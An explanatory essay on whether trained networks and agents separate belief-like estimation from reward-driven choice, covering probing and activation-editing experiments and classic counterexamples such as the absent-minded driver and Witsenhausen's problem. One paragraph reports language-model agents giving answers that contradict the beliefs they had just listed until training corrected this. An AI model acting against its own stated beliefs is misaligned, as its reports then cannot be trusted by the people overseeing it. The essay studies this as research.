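Large language models also contain belief-like states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.2 read a long series of numbers whose average jumped from 300 to 700 halfway through, and the model's activations moved to a new region after the jump. It also warns that purely linear methods may describe these activations badly because they lie on curved surfaces.

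### Two processes in a loop

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of whether networks use their posteriors. They connected two simple random machines so that each one's output was the other's input, and trained a four-layer transformer to predict both outputs. In the main experiment, one machine was a version of Mess3 with three hidden states, and the other had two hidden states. They prove that if an observer sees everything the machines exchange and starts with independent estimates of their states, the estimates stay independent, so the observer can keep a separate posterior for each machine.

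Linear probes recovered both posteriors from the trained network with an *R*² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then changed one machine's posterior at a time by overwriting the matching part of the activations with that machine's posterior from an unrelated sequence. They left the other machine's posterior alone. If the network uses the two posteriors separately, its prediction should match what Bayes' rule gives for the new combination.

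They measured how much closer the edit moved the prediction to this target, as a percentage of the original distance. A score of 100 per cent means the prediction hit the target, and a negative score means it moved further away. The main experiment scored about 98 per cent. When they wrote in a mixture of the old and new posteriors, the prediction moved to the right place in between, so the network hadn't just memorised a response to each familiar posterior.

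The method worked much less well when they replaced the two-state machine with another, called sns, which emits one of its symbols only when it resets:

| First machine | Second machine | Posterior edited | Distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Two-state machine | Either | About 98% |
| Mess3 | sns | Mess3 | 74% |
| Mess3 | sns | sns | 90% |
| sns | Mess3 | sns | 69% |
| sns | Mess3 | Mess3 | −41% |

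In the last row, the edit was worse than doing nothing, partly because it also disturbed the network's information about sns. A more careful edit that avoided this raised the score to 14 per cent, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know what causes the rest of the problem. The simpler edit scored above 96 per cent on everything else they tried, including chains of up to five machines.

Ehrlich and colleagues changed the activations after the last layer, when the only remaining step was to convert them into probabilities for the next symbol. The successful edits therefore show that the network's predictions depend on these activations, but they can't show how the network would update an altered posterior when more symbols arrived.

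Another problem is that an edit of this kind may work only because it has changed a stored prediction, since a posterior determines the prediction for the next symbol and changing one normally changes the other. To address this, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also changes posteriors in directions that leave the next prediction the same. These changes still had a distinctive effect on the model's later representations, which is better evidence that the model uses more than the prediction.

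All the networks described so far were trained to predict. They take no actions and receive no rewards, and the machines they predict have no goals either. Predicting well requires little more than a posterior over hidden states. An agent that maximises reward can often do so with just a counter or a fixed routine, so finding a posterior in a predictor is only weak evidence that an agent would have one. These experiments are good evidence that training can produce an inference module, but the networks they studied have no control module that could use it.

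### Learning the value of a smell

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks, which update a fixed-length list of numbers after each observation, to estimate value, or expected future reward. The networks learned from prediction errors like *δ*, without any explicit information about hidden states.

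The tasks came from earlier experiments in which a mouse smelled an odour and received a drink between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version the drink always came. In the other it was omitted in 10 per cent of trials without any signal, so a waiting mouse could be in either of two hidden states, one in which a drink was on its way and one in which the trial was already over. In this second version, the posterior probability of a drink starts at 0.9 after the odour. It falls to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, if none has come by the time half the drinks would have arrived.

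This uncertainty explains an odd pattern in the mice's dopamine neurons. When the drink always came, the neurons responded less to later drinks, because a drink that must arrive by 2.8 seconds becomes more expected as time passes. When the drink sometimes failed to come, the neurons responded more to later drinks, as they should if the mouse was gradually becoming less confident that one would come. The trained networks' prediction errors showed both patterns and nearly matched those of a model that computed the exact posterior.

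Hennig and colleagues also checked whether the networks contained the posterior. They divided time into steps of 0.2 seconds, which gave 25 hidden states, and trained 12 networks of 50 units each on each task. The average *R*² of a linear probe for the posterior was 0.61 when the drink always came and 0.67 when it sometimes didn't, up from 0.38 and 0.41 before training. Training on a single number, the value, had therefore made the networks more informative about a posterior with 25 components. Networks also became more belief-like when trained on another task, in which the size of the drink changed every few trials without warning.

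Two further results count against the idea that the networks relied on the posterior to estimate value. Networks with only two units estimated value accurately but held much less information about the posterior. Some networks with random, untrained connections did nearly as well as trained ones when the researchers chose the scale of those connections carefully and trained only the final step, which estimates value. A probe could also recover the posterior from these random networks.

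The random networks did not behave like the posterior over time. When drinks sometimes fail to come, the posterior returns to its resting point about 15 steps after an odour if nothing else happens, but the best random networks took about 200 steps. The trained networks were much closer to the posterior and, like it, reacted for longer to an odour than to a drink. Hennig and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine how a representation changes, as well as what they can decode from it.

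They also describe an intervention on the mice themselves. When the experimenters switched off the prefrontal cortex in the version of the task with missing drinks, the prediction errors resembled those in the version where drinks always came. We would expect this if the prefrontal cortex helps estimate whether a drink is still on its way. The mice could still judge when a drink was due, so other parts of the brain probably handle timing. But switching off a region is much cruder than writing in a chosen posterior, and it can't show that the region represents probabilities.

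In all these tasks, neither the networks nor the mice could affect what happened. The networks only had to forecast reward, which is closer to desire than forecasting the next symbol is, but they never had to choose anything.

### Agents trained to act

Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks that learn how much reward to expect from each available action. During training, the networks' activations came to carry more information about the posterior for variables that mattered to the best choice, and less about the posterior for other variables. Networks that carried more of this information also tended to earn more reward. This fits Rosas's concession that an efficient inference module would track only what is relevant to the task. It also means the reward shapes what the inference module contains.

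The result was less encouraging in ForageWorld, a much richer environment that Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. An agent in ForageWorld has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid, of which it sees only 9 by 11 squares at a time. The agents were model-free, meaning their designers gave them no separate component for predicting the environment, but they still behaved as if they planned. They explored each new arena in widening loops, then went straight back to places where they had found food, favouring those where they had met fewer predators.

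A linear probe on these agents' activations could recover their position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future with better than chance accuracy. But the agents had been trained to predict their own position as well as to earn reward. When the researchers trained agents on reward alone, the probe did no better than chance. These agents also did worse in large arenas, so information about position was useful to them even though they didn't learn it from reward alone. A probe for position is also a weaker test than a probe for the posterior, because it doesn't show whether the network represents uncertainty about the position.

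In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tried to measure reward and hidden state separately. In one task, digits appear one at a time. The agent chooses about half of them, and the rest are random. It receives a reward at the end if the number of 1s is even. If the agent chooses the last digit and knows whether the count so far is odd or even, it can always win. Otherwise it wins half the time. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an agent that has lost track.

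With a weak learning algorithm, the agents did no better than random play, and a probe couldn't recover the state. With a stronger algorithm, they reached about 80 per cent of the best success rate, and the probe could partly recover the state. Allchin then tried many other rules. Rules under which no digit ever takes two different states to the same next state, such as counting odd and even, proved especially hard. Under these rules, the agent can never forget the past and start again. On 86 of 103 such rules, the probe fell short of his threshold, although the same kind of network could learn the state when he trained it to directly.

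Most of these failures came with poor reward, and agents rarely earned a high reward without encoding the state. This is some evidence that agents which act well keep track of what is hidden. However, agents in these tasks could always work out the state exactly from the history. They needed memory but didn't need to represent probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents learn a posterior.

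Language models allow a more direct comparison because they can write their beliefs down. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), an agent investigates a hidden fact, and at each turn it must list the answers it still considers possible before it acts. It keeps no record of its earlier reasoning, so this list carries its beliefs from one turn to the next. The designers in effect built the interface between an inference module and a control module by hand. The agents still gave answers that went against their stated beliefs, so explicit beliefs evidently don't guarantee that an agent will act on them. The researchers calculated the exact posterior and used it to reward both accurate lists and well-chosen actions, which taught the agents to act on what they believed.

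### What a successful probe shows

Untrained networks give the clearest reason not to read too much into a probe's success. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments, probes for the posterior already had an *R*² of at least 0.83 before any training. The sequences were only eight symbols long, and the last few symbols largely determine the posterior, so a network that just passes its input along already contains most of the information about it. The probes also sometimes picked out faint patterns that matched the posterior but had little influence on the output. Ehrlich and colleagues' edits worked well only after they found out how the network's activations encode the posterior.

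Even a probe and an edit together can't show that a network computes probabilities. In the tiger problem, the agent that only counts reports stores a whole number from −3 to 3. A straight line fitted from this count to the posterior, with the seven values weighted equally, has an *R*² of 0.93, far higher than Hennig and colleagues found in their trained networks. Changing the count from one to two makes the agent behave just as if its posterior had risen from 0.850 to 0.970. The agent passes both tests even though it contains no information about how reliable its hearing is.

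The result also depends on the researcher's choice of model, because fitting a probe requires first deciding what the hidden states are. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They use the smallest because its posteriors contain exactly the information needed to predict the future. In the tiger problem, the probability that the tiger is on the left and the probability that the next report will be "left" are linearly related. A linear probe that finds one will find the other equally well, so it can't show whether the network represents the tiger's location or the next report.

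Ehrlich and colleagues prove a stronger result of this kind. Any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two machines in a loop, often in more than one way, even if two machines didn't produce it. They leave open which description a transformer would tend to use. For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden process, so researchers can't compute the exact posterior that these methods start from.

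The findings still have value despite these objections. A counter that tracks the evidence does part of what a belief does, and the fractals would be hard to explain if the networks weren't tracking something very like a posterior. But the findings are strongest for prediction in small artificial worlds and get weaker as the systems become more like agents.

### Looking for a desire

A separate desire component, by contrast, would have to change when the reward changes and stay the same when the agent merely learns something new. None of the experiments above isolates such a component.

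Hennig and colleagues' networks contain an estimate of value, but the researchers built it in as the output, and it changes with every odour and every drink. ForageWorld agents have a fixed reward function, although their desires seem to change because they head for water when thirsty. The agents observe their thirst, so in a POMDP it is part of the state of the world, and information about it belongs to the inference module.

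Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, suggest why a separate component may be hard to find. They argue that a recurrent network trained to act doesn't need the whole posterior, only the rate at which the expected cost would change if the state changed slightly. This rate is the gradient of the value function, and it combines an estimate of the state with information about what matters.

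The drifting ship shows how the two can merge. The inference module estimates the ship's position as *m*, and the costs and the ship's dynamics determine a number *K*. One network might store *m* and leave the rest of the computation to its output. Another might store the product *Km*, which is proportional to the gradient. With all the constants at 1, *K* is 1.618, so when the ship seems to be 10 metres off course, the second network stores 16.18. If being off course becomes four times as costly, *K* rises to 4.83, and the second network should store 48.3 after exactly the same readings. A linear probe fitted to either version of the second network would recover *m* perfectly, because dividing by a constant is a linear operation. A researcher using the probe would therefore report a belief state, even though the stored number also depends on the reward.

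Training on reward alone rarely produced the structure that Leeftink and colleagues describe. On a balancing task for which they could calculate the correct gradients, most networks trained only on reward contained no information about the gradient beyond what could be worked out from the state. Nearly all networks contained such information when an added training goal pushed them towards the gradient, and simulated humanoid robots trained this way moved better. Even these networks had learned a gradient of value, which depends on both the world model and the reward, rather than a separate record of the reward.

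A more direct test would use two networks that face the same world with different rewards. We could train one on the tiger problem with a penalty of 100 and the other with a penalty of 20, then give both the reports "left, left". The first should listen again and the second should open the right-hand door. If training had produced separate modules for processing reports and choosing actions, we could connect the first network's report module to the second's choice module, and the combined network should open the door. The two networks might store the same information in different formats, so we would probably have to fit a translation between them first. That translation would have to work for every history, and we could not adjust it to produce the choices we hoped to see.

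## Where estimation and choice cannot be separated

Swapping modules between two networks could fail even if each was the best possible network of its size. The separation principle assumes an agent that can store its whole belief state, never forgets, makes its decisions alone and has a correct model of the world. Rosas accepts that the separation between estimation and choice can fail when an agent has limited resources, a wrong model or other agents to deal with, and that what the agent should represent may then depend on what it wants.

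### One bit of memory for two coins

Suppose an agent sees the results of independent tosses of two fair coins, A and B. It then leaves the room and can take only one bit with it. Outside, it earns 1 if it correctly names the face of one of the coins.

An agent with one bit of memory has to know its reward before it decides what to remember. If the question is always about the same coin, the agent should store that coin's face. If the reward switches from coin A to coin B after the agent has left the room, it can only guess B's face. With two bits, it could store both faces and answer either question. If a one-bit agent is rewarded for saying whether the coins match, it should store "same" or "different", and its posterior for each coin will still be ½.

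The best choice can also change suddenly. If the question is about A with probability 0.7 and about B otherwise, storing A gives the right answer with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, and storing B gives 0.65. Once the question is more likely to be about B, the agent should store B instead.

The inference module therefore depends on the reward, a dependence that a derivation of the belief-desire division has to rule out. But the reward only determines which coin the agent knows about and doesn't affect which face it thinks that coin shows. Whatever the agent has stored, it can still compute the correct posterior given that one bit.

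The reader who told Rosas that some beliefs are wasteful made a similar point about animals. Evolution has mostly equipped them to model what helps them find food and mates and avoid predators, so they don't study rocks. Humans are a partial exception, because their way of life is so varied that nobody can predict which facts will be useful, and the study of rocks eventually led to mining and metalwork. The human case suggests that an agent that doesn't know what it will want later has a reason to estimate and store more than its present task requires.

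### Compression that works for any reward

Some compression doesn't depend on the reward. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how to build simulated worlds that need little computation, for testing AI agents before release. A simulation doesn't have to copy the real world as long as it reproduces the agent's interface, meaning the probability of everything the agent might experience given each sequence of actions it might take.

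In a version of one of Rosas's examples, a robot deals cards from a shuffled deck, sees only whether each card is red or black, and can reshuffle the full deck at any time. A full simulation would have to track the order of the deck, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possibilities. But the robot's future experience depends only on how many red and black cards it has dealt since the last shuffle. These two counts have 27 × 27 = 729 possible combinations, and the robot could not distinguish a simulation that stores only the counts from the real deck.

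Rosas and colleagues prove that every world model that predicts using only past information reduces to the same smallest model of this kind once we merge states that lead to identical predictions. Two agents with the same interface could start with quite different hidden states and end up with the same compressed model.

This compression discards only what the agent could never detect. If the agent with the two coins might see either of them again, the compressed model has to include both faces, even if only A affects the reward. Rosas and colleagues allow the reward to be part of what the agent experiences, and if it is the only part, B disappears from the model. Discarding anything the agent could detect therefore has to depend on what it wants, or at least on what it might come to want.

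Even smaller models sometimes exist, but their "probabilities" can be negative. We can't simulate them by drawing states at random, and their states are very hard to interpret. An agent under strong pressure to save memory might therefore end up with something that predicts well but isn't recognisably an estimate of anything.

### Paying to notice and to remember

The separation principle can still hold when gathering information carries a penalty. In the tiger problem, the penalty for each report affects only the control module.

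The boundary is less clear when an agent decides how closely to look. Suppose a quantity has variance 1 before the agent looks, and looking reduces the variance to *v*. The agent loses *w* for each unit of remaining variance, and looking costs ½ ln(1/*v*), a standard measure of the information gained. Its total loss is

*wv* + ½ ln(1/*v*)

which is lowest at *v* = 1/(2*w*), or at *v* = 1 if *w* is below ½. If *w* is 5, the agent should look closely enough to reduce the variance to 0.1. If *w* is 1, it should stop at 0.5, and if *w* is 0.4, it shouldn't look at all. Economists call this rational inattention. If we count looking as an action, the theorem still applies. If we count it as part of perception, perception depends on the reward.

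Memory is harder to reclassify. *Theory for Optimal Estimation and Control under Resource Limitations* (Tottori and Kobayashi, 2024) models a cell that tracks a fluctuating condition in its surroundings, such as the concentration of a chemical. Its receptors give noisy readings. Its memory is a single number that drifts at random, and changing that number uses energy. The cell has to minimise the sum of two terms, one proportional to its squared estimation error and the other to the squared rate at which it changes its memory.

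If memory were noiseless and used no resources, the best strategy would be a Kalman filter, which always uses past readings. With these limits, the best strategy switches abruptly between using memory and ignoring it. The cell should start storing its readings once the penalty for errors passes a certain level, and stop once memory becomes too noisy or uses too many resources. The penalty for errors doesn't appear in the Kalman filter, but in this model it determines whether the cell keeps any record of the past.

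If a cell's memory is noisy enough, the cell should use it only when its receptors' readings are moderately noisy. It doesn't need memory when the readings are good, and very noisy readings are presumably not worth storing. Tottori and Kobayashi add that a cell wouldn't have to solve their equations, since evolution may have found the solution.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also change what a belief is based on. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1.

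The driver can't tell the exits apart, so he needs one rule for both. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he can expect

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so randomising beats any fixed rule. An agent that remembers everything never gains from randomising, but the driver does because he would like to act differently at the two exits and has no other way to do so.

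When he finds himself at an exit, his posterior probability that it is the first depends on his policy. In three journeys with *p* = 2/3, he reaches the first exit three times and the second exit twice on average, so a natural value for this probability is 3/5. If he always continued, it would be ½. A belief state, by contrast, depends only on the history and the world model.

Suppose he now uses this 3/5 to choose a new value of *p* for the rest of the drive. His expected payoff is

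3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit can expect only 1, less than the 4/3 of his original plan. By reasoning from his belief in this way, he has made himself worse off.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver can change only what he does at the exit in front of him. If he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so the original plan is consistent. But because both actions are worth the same, a control module that receives only the figure of 3/5 has no basis for choosing 2/3 over any other probability of continuing. The 2/3 comes from planning the whole journey in advance.

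McGregor and colleagues use a version in which the exits go on forever and success means leaving at the second. If the driver continues at each exit with probability *p*, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is ½. At the start, an observer can say that the driver believes he hasn't passed an exit yet. After he passes one, value-laden filtering updates this to the belief that he is at the second exit, where he should leave for certain. But he still leaves with probability ½, so the updated belief doesn't fit his behaviour.

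In their overview paper, McGregor and colleagues explain that beliefs attributed to a limited agent update properly if, whenever the agent could follow either of two policies, it could also follow one until some particular history occurs and then switch to the other. A driver without memory can't do that, because he would have to notice that the history had occurred. They conclude that no belief attributed to him will update by their rule, but strictly speaking there are exceptions. An observer could say the driver believes that nothing he does makes any difference. That belief would survive every update, but it wouldn't explain why he continues half the time.

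### A mover and a guesser

A forgetful agent is much like a team whose members can't talk to each other. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that even the simplest kind of separation can fail for such an agent or team. Engineers knew that linear rules are best for problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, such as steering the drifting ship. The proof covered only a single controller with perfect memory, though some supposed that the result held however the information was distributed.

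In his counterexample, a mover sees the exact position *x* of an object, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, and can shift it. A guesser then gets a reading of the new position with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and has to guess where the object is. The two share a single cost:

*k*² × (size of the shift)² + (error of the guess)²

If the guesser also knew *x*, the mover could leave the object alone and the guesser could name its position exactly, so the cost would be zero.

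With *σ* = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the two best linear rules each have an average cost of 0.96. The mover either leaves the object almost where it is, so nearly all of the cost comes from the guesser's errors, or pulls it almost to zero, so nearly all of the cost comes from the shift.

Suppose the mover shifts the object to +5 if *x* is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average squared shift is 10.1, so the average penalty for moving the object is 0.04 × 10.1 = 0.404. The mover is using the object's position to signal the sign of *x* to the guesser. The guesser only has to tell +5 from −5 with noise of standard deviation 1, so it almost never makes a mistake, and the average penalty for its errors is below 0.0001. The total penalty is less than half that of the best linear rules.

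The guesser still applies Bayes' rule, but it must know the mover's rule to do so. Suppose its reading is 3. If the mover leaves every object alone, the best guess is 3 × 25/26 ≈ 2.88. If the mover uses the ±5 scheme, the best guess is 5. The ship's helmsman could subtract the effect of his own steering from each reading, but the guesser doesn't know how far the mover has shifted the object.

The guesser's estimate therefore also depends on the penalties. If *k*, which sets the penalty for shifting the object, rises from 0.2 to 2, the best mover hardly shifts it. A guesser who had been using the ±5 scheme should then change its answer from 5 to 2.88, even though the reading, the noise and the starting distribution are the same.

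*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) determines exactly where this failure occurs in Witsenhausen's problem. If *σ* is at most ½, linear rules are optimal for every *k*. For larger *σ*, they are optimal only if *k* is at or above a threshold, which is about 1.98 for *σ* = 5 and approaches 2 as *σ* grows. Below the threshold, the ratio of new position to old under the mover's optimal rule does not approach a limit as the old position gets larger. Lu and Li prove that no function in a very broad class of well-behaved functions, including all polynomials, can match this rule exactly, but simple rules may still come close.

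The form of the cost function also matters. Bansal and Basar show in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* that linear rules are optimal in a family of similar two-stage problems whenever the cost contains no product of the two controllers' actions. Witsenhausen's cost contains one because the guess has to match a position that the mover has altered. So a team whose members can't share information may still be able to separate estimation from choice, depending on what it is trying to achieve.

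### When the model excludes the truth

An agent with a wrong model can fail even if it works alone and remembers everything. Suppose the tiger agent's first report is right 85 per cent of the time, but every later report repeats the first. In the agent's model the reports are independent, so the true process has zero probability. With a penalty of 100, the agent listens three times, computes a posterior of 0.995 and opens a door. It is right only 85 per cent of the time, so it can expect −6.5 from opening the door and −3 from listening, a total of −9.5, compared with −7.5 if it had opened a door after one report.

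A second mistake can offset the first, as it did for the agent whose hearing got worse. An agent that also believed its hearing was right 99.5 per cent of the time would be sure enough to open a door after a single report. It would get −7.5, which is more than the agent with only the first mistake gets.

The best false model can also depend on the reward. Suppose the agent may walk away from the doors for a reward of −4, and its designer must choose between two false models that both treat the reports as independent. The first sets the agent's hearing accuracy at 99.5 per cent and the second at 50 per cent. With the first model, the agent listens once and opens a door, while with the second it walks away immediately.

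| Penalty for meeting the tiger | Confident agent's real value | Doubtful agent's real value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.5 | −4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −4 |

If the designer had the true model, the same posterior would work for both penalties. Without it, the designer should choose the less confident model for the large penalty and the more confident one for the small penalty. The choice of inference module then depends on the reward, even though both agents have enough memory and computing power.

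### Whether wishful thinking can be rational

Rosas suggests that motivated reasoning and wishful thinking might be rational responses to limited resources. The two-coin example only weakly supports this. The agent's reward determined which coin it remembered, but wishful thinking would require the agent to believe that the coin had landed the way it wanted.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, model people who act rationally on beliefs biased by a limit such as fading memory. In a simulated navigation task, they recovered the strength of this limit from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour. This explains errors well without calling people irrational, but getting lost because of a forgotten turning isn't wishful thinking.

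The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed a model in 2002 that comes closer. In a simplified version, a student decides whether to study for an exam. Studying has a utility of −6 for her and passing has a utility of 20, and she can't pass without studying. If she studies, her chance of passing is 0.5 if her practice test went badly and 0.9 otherwise. When the time comes to study, she gives later benefits only half their weight, so she studies only if her chance of passing is above 0.6. Before then, she would want to study even with a chance of 0.5, since 20 × 0.5 − 6 = 4. After a bad practice test, she would be better off forgetting the result.

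However, she may realise that she tends to forget bad results. If she always forgets them, she learns nothing from remembering no bad result, and she should use her average chance of passing. If half of her practice tests go badly, the average is 0.7, and she studies every time. If 80 per cent go badly, it is 0.58, and she never studies, even after the tests that went well. Bénabou and Tirole likewise found that positive thinking could be self-defeating.

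In the model, a belief shaped by desire can help the student, but only because her willpower is weak. With better self-control, she would have no reason to forget anything. Forgetting can be a sensible strategy for her even if her evidence doesn't support the belief it leaves her with.

Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett objected in 2009 that many supposedly useful false beliefs are really cautious ways of acting. A hiker who jumps away from a stick may think there is only a 5 per cent chance that it is a snake, but jump because a bite would be terrible. Her belief is accurate, and her control module produces the caution. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, met their criteria for false beliefs that evolution had favoured.

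Limited time for thinking doesn't favour wishful thinking either. An agent that can't consider every possible future should skip those that are very unlikely, or where considering them wouldn't change how it acts. Wishful thinkers skip the bad futures, which are often the ones worth preparing for.

### Approximating the ideal or departing from it

One reading of all these cases is that real agents approximate the ideal as well as they can. LessWrong's *Bounded Rationality* takes this view of limited agents in general, describing bounded rationality as a type of rationality, not irrationality. On this reading, agents get closer to the separation principle as their limits ease. The agent with the coins fits this well, because a second bit of memory would make its inference module independent of the reward. Tottori and Kobayashi's cell fits less well. It would use the Kalman filter if memory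 became free and noiseless, but before the switch it has no memory of its readings, so it isn't a slightly worse version of the filter.

Alternatively, the ideal of an agent with separate modules may misdescribe real agents. The Effective Altruism Forum post *orthogonality is expensive* discusses an argument for this from machine learning. Model-free agents learn values or policies directly from reward, and don't divide cleanly into a world model, a set of goals and a planner. They cope badly when the reward changes, but they need less computation to run because much of it was done during training. If this is right, an agent may lack separate modules because it is efficient, and getting better at its task need not move it towards having them.

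We could test which description fits a particular agent by giving it more memory or more time to think and checking whether its estimates come to depend less on its reward. The absent-minded driver's estimates would, since one bit of memory would let him leave at the second exit every time. The mover and guesser's estimates would not, because the guesser still wouldn't know the object's original position, however much memory and computing power each of them had. More computing power wouldn't help the tiger agent with the repeating reports either, because it already applies its false model perfectly.
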